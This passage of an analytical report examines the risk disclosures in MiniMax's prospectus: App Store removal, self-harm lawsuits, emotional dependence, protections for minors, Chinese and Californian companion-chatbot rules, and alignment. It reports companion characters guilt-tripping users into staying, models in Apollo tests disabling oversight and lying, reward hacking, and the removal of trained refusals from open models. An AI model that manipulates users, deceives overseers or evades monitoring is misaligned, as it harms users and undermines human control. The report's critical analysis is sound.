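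Crossing the line might not stop Americans from trading MiniMax's shares. The rule exempts securities that already trade on an exchange, as long as the buyer gains no more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. The exemption probably did not cover some purchases in the IPO, and MiniMax told investors that some American buyers would likely have to notify the Treasury. The convertible bonds it sold in July 2026 may have raised the same issue. A prohibition would therefore mainly make it harder for MiniMax to raise new money from Americans, a serious problem for a company that spends far more than it earns.

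MiniMax warns that the United States could tighten the rule or narrow the exemption for listed shares, citing White House policy statements from early 2025. It does not mention the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Trump signed as part of a defence bill on 18 December 2025, three days before MiniMax published the pack. The act strengthens the legal basis for the restrictions, extends them to fields such as hypersonic systems, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The 2025 rule stays in force until the Treasury replaces it. The final prospectus, which came 13 days after the signing, still describes tighter controls only as something the government might consider.

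## Harm to users, misuse and misaligned models

In mid-December 2024, Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in what MiniMax calls "certain jurisdictions", and new users there could not download it until mid-February 2025. This is the only app removal MiniMax describes to investors, although Chinese regulators can suspend Xingye.

### Talkie's two months off the App Store

During the removal, Talkie averaged about 16,800 fewer downloads a day than before, or roughly a million fewer over two months. MiniMax told investors the effect was not material, because existing users kept their access and Talkie stayed available on Google Play and in other countries.

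Chen reported on the removal about six days after it began, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*. Talkie's team told users that the cause was "technical reasons" and that a fix would come soon. MiniMax declined to comment. Chen cited Sensor Tower, a data firm, for Talkie's rank as the fourth-most downloaded app in the United States in the first half of 2024, presumably among AI apps, since its rival Character.ai came tenth.

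A year later MiniMax gave investors a different account. It said that Apple had not specified a reason and that, as far as MiniMax knew, no product defect or illegality was involved. If Apple gave no reason, it is hard to see how Talkie's team knew the problem was technical.

MiniMax's changes suggest that content led to the removal. It rewrote its guidelines on inappropriate material, including vulgar content and copyright infringement, and sent difficult cases to human reviewers. It also made violations easier for users to report and added Apple's policies to its compliance checks. The directors believe these steps are enough to prevent another removal, which implies they have some idea what caused the first. MiniMax also mentions the removal in its risk factor on AI safety, right after warning that harmful user behaviour can attract scrutiny from app stores.

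### Self-harm and emotional dependence

In the same risk factor, MiniMax warns that people may blame its products for self-harm, suicide or violence, or for "undue emotional dependence", particularly among minors. It adds that "certain AI companies" already face lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly contributed to users' self-harm or suicide, but doesn't name them.

The best-known lawsuits at the time were against OpenAI and Character.AI, whose app was Talkie's closest rival. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead and was willing to treat the app as a product, which meant its maker could be liable for a defective design. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide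 with him. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, the week MiniMax listed.

MiniMax expects similar claims of negligence, wrongful death, product liability, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law if such incidents involve its own products. None of these claims depends on a special AI statute. The company doesn't estimate the possible cost, but it discloses in the business chapter that it carries no product liability insurance, because Chinese law doesn't require it. MiniMax would therefore have to pay any damages from these claims itself.

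The warning about dependence is awkward for MiniMax because attachment is much of what it sells. MiniMax writes in the business chapter that Talkie and Xingye characters remember earlier conversations, which allows "personal bond formation". Users spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to the consultancy CIC, and MiniMax cites this as a strength. Paying subscribers get characters with better memories. Free users of Talkie see advertisements, for which MiniMax generally earns US$2 to US$10 per thousand views.

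MiniMax doesn't say when dependence becomes "undue" or how many people use the apps far more than average. The company would probably lose advertising revenue if it got its heaviest users to cut down.

In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six companion apps, including Talkie, responded to 1,200 goodbyes. They counted replies that used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. Talkie's characters sent such replies after more than half of the goodbyes, one of the highest rates in the group, while a wellness app never did. In separate experiments, these kinds of replies made people keep chatting for longer. The study doesn't show that Talkie harmed anyone, but its finding that the app discouraged people from leaving is relevant to a warning about dependence.

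### Protections for minors

Both companion apps remind users during long sessions that they are talking to a virtual character. Both also have a teen mode, which blocks access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and stops users from searching for, creating, editing or sharing characters.

Teen mode protects only teenagers who have it switched on. When describing it, MiniMax doesn't explain how the apps establish a user's age or say how many of their users are minors. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

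MiniMax says its systems screen conversations about self-harm for danger in real time. The systems can show a warning, redirect the conversation or pass it to a human reviewer, and the most serious cases go to a safety team. MiniMax doesn't report how many conversations reach that team or how quickly the team responds.

The night-time curfew fits a wider Chinese policy. MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025) describes a mode for children that the CAC, China's internet regulator, developed with phone makers and large platforms such as Douyin and WeChat. MLex (2025) reported that in September 2025 MiniMax was one of 40 companies, research institutes and law firms behind a set of ethical norms for AI services used by minors. The norms are a voluntary "consensus", so investors can learn little from them about what MiniMax would do if protecting children cost it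 money.

### China's rules on human-like AI

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Xingye fits that description. MiniMax had published its post-hearing information pack six days earlier, and it published its final prospectus four days after the draft. The prospectus describes the apps' safeguards but does not mention the draft rules.

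| What the draft asked of providers | What MiniMax describes |
|---|---|
| Remind users that they are talking to an AI | Reminders during long sessions |
| Suggest a break after two hours of continuous use | No break reminder |
| Recognise likely minors and switch them to a minors' mode | A teen mode, but no method of recognising minors |
| Get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship | No consent step |
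| Have a person take over if a user declares an intention to commit suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Human review and a safety team, but no outside contact |

MiniMax may have had measures that it didn't describe, but the comparison suggests that Xingye needed new features. MiniMax could have warned investors about this in the prospectus. The draft also called for a security assessment of any such service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, thresholds that Xingye almost certainly exceeds.

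The CAC and four other departments issued the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They are stricter about children than the draft because they ban services that offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners. MiniMax therefore has to identify which Xingye users are minors, the subject it told investors least about. The app remains part of the company's plans, and its annual report lists Talkie and Xingye among the products it upgraded in 2025.

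Like the Interim Measures, these rules shouldn't affect Talkie. But a California law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. The governor signed the law in October 2025, well before the listing, yet MiniMax doesn't mention it in the safety risk factor.

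### Deepfakes, disinformation and cyberattacks

MiniMax lists four kinds of misuse in the safety risk factor:

- **Fraud:** fake images, video and text that let criminals impersonate people or forge documents.
- **Disinformation:** realistic synthetic media that spreads false claims.
- **Privacy:** invented identities and the manipulation of personal data.
- **Cybersecurity:** convincing phishing messages and ways around security measures.

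The list could apply to almost any AI developer, and MiniMax doesn't connect it to its own products. Hailuo AI can animate an uploaded photograph. The company's speech model can copy a voice from a recording without a transcript, and MiniMax promotes the result as close to a native speaker. Together, these tools could produce a video of a real person saying something they never said. In its description of the speech model, MiniMax doesn't mention checking that people have agreed to have their voices copied.

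In another risk factor, on flaws and inappropriate use, MiniMax concedes that it cannot control how people use its models, even with a user agreement. It warns of biased applications, breaches of privacy and personality rights, and users who rely on inaccurate answers. It describes the consequences largely in commercial terms, such as lost customers, a weaker brand and stronger competitors. Investors need to know about these effects, but the description gives little indication of how much harm a fraud victim might suffer.

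### The warning about misaligned models

The most unusual passage in the safety risk factor concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend. MiniMax writes that advanced models may "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests". This can happen because developers don't write a model's goals into it directly. They reward behaviour that scores well in training, and the model may learn to pursue high scores in ways nobody wanted. For example, a companion character rewarded for long conversations might learn to make users feel guilty about leaving.

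MiniMax also warns that models may fail in "high-stakes or novel situations". Testing can miss such failures because good results show only that a model behaves well in situations like the tests.

The company then says that models could develop "emergent capabilities, such as strategic planning or deception" that their developers did not anticipate. Emergent capabilities appear as models become larger or more capable, without anyone specifically training for them. Deception is the more troubling example because a deceptive model could mislead its developers about whether it is safe. Researchers had already seen deception in experiments, though MiniMax presents it as a possibility. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, reported that several leading models sometimes disabled oversight or lied about their actions in tests where their goals conflicted with their developers'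 wishes. The scenarios were artificial, and Apollo did not test MiniMax's models.

Planning is an odd example of an unexpected ability, since MiniMax trains for it and advertises it. MiniMax says in the business chapter that its M2 model can plan and carry out long tasks using a web browser and the command line. Its agent app breaks a goal into steps and can connect to services such as Slack and GitHub. MiniMax doesn't tell investors that a misaligned model with those tools could do more damage than one that only writes text.

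Finally, MiniMax warns that rapid progress and competitive pressure may worsen these risks. A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. MiniMax attributes the release of "untrustworthy AI systems" to third parties, but it is under the same pressure. It released M2 four months after M1, and it admits in a separate risk factor on software defects that some flaws emerge only after release, especially when it launches updates "under a tight schedule".

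Some of this wording closely resembles *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay that the American developer Anthropic published in 2023. Both discuss rapid progress, competitive races, "untrustworthy AI systems" and mistakes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic said the results could be catastrophic, whereas MiniMax lists reputational damage, regulatory scrutiny and a loss of user trust. A prospectus is about harm to the company, so some narrowing is natural, but a reader who knew only MiniMax's version might think that deceptive AI was mainly a risk to a company's reputation.

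The press does not seem to have commented on the passage at the time. Liu, for example, focused on how quickly MiniMax was going public and on its losses.

### What MiniMax does about it

In the business chapter, MiniMax describes safety work at each stage of a model's development and use. The company cleans the training data and filters inputs and outputs, as it does for banned content. It also fine-tunes its models on examples that pair dangerous requests with refusals, and uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers and penalise harmful ones.

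These standard methods address much of the misuse list but do far less about deception or misaligned goals. Teaching a model to refuse a request for bomb instructions doesn't reveal whether it would lie about its actions during a long task. MiniMax calls the programme "safety and alignment", but here alignment mostly means refusing harmful requests and giving answers people prefer. The company describes no test for deception, attempts to escape human control, or dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

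The directors nevertheless consider the company's measures "adequate and effective" and consistent with industry standards. They base this on its monitoring tools, definitions of harm, procedure for escalating serious cases and continuing improvements. All of these concern harmful content. The directors may be right about that problem, but these measures don't address the alignment warning.

MiniMax discloses little about the resources behind this work. It had 385 full-time employees in September 2025, including 284 in research and development. It divides the researchers into groups for text, video and audio models, computing infrastructure and products, with no group for safety. Serious cases go to a safety team, but MiniMax does not disclose the team's size or budget. The company plans to hire 150 researchers and engineers and about 70 product and sales specialists over five years, but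 specifies no number for safety.

MiniMax reports that its offices used 935.64 tons of tap water in nine months, and it has a target for reducing water use relative to revenue by 2030. Its list of material environmental, social and governance topics includes climate change, data privacy and intellectual property but not model safety. The main safety figure it publishes is the 96.8% success rate of its content filters.

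MiniMax had also made a more specific promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out which severe risks they would consider intolerable, how they would test for them, and when they would stop developing or releasing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such frameworks. MiniMax's account of its safety work in the prospectus mentions neither the commitments nor a framework, although either would have been natural to cite beside a warning about deceptive models.

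### Open models

MiniMax releases some models openly, including M1 and M2, so anyone can download and modify them. When M2 came out, it ranked first among open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used comparison. In its risk factor on open-source technology, MiniMax warns that competitors could build rival products from its models and that disputes over open-source licences could force it to publish its own code or redesign its products, but it does not mention misuse.

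That is a serious omission, because open release removes several of the protections that MiniMax describes elsewhere. Its filters run on its own servers, so they don't check what a downloaded model produces. The model's trained refusals come with the download, but a user with modest technical skill can often remove them with further training. MiniMax also can't take back downloaded copies from people who misuse them, though it can close their accounts on its own service.

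Open release also lets outside researchers examine the model for the deceptive behaviour that MiniMax warns about. Whether this safety benefit outweighs the danger depends largely on what the model can do, so developers need to test for dangerous abilities before they release it. MiniMax describes quality checks, security audits and compliance reviews before a launch, but no separate test for deciding whether a model is safe to release openly.
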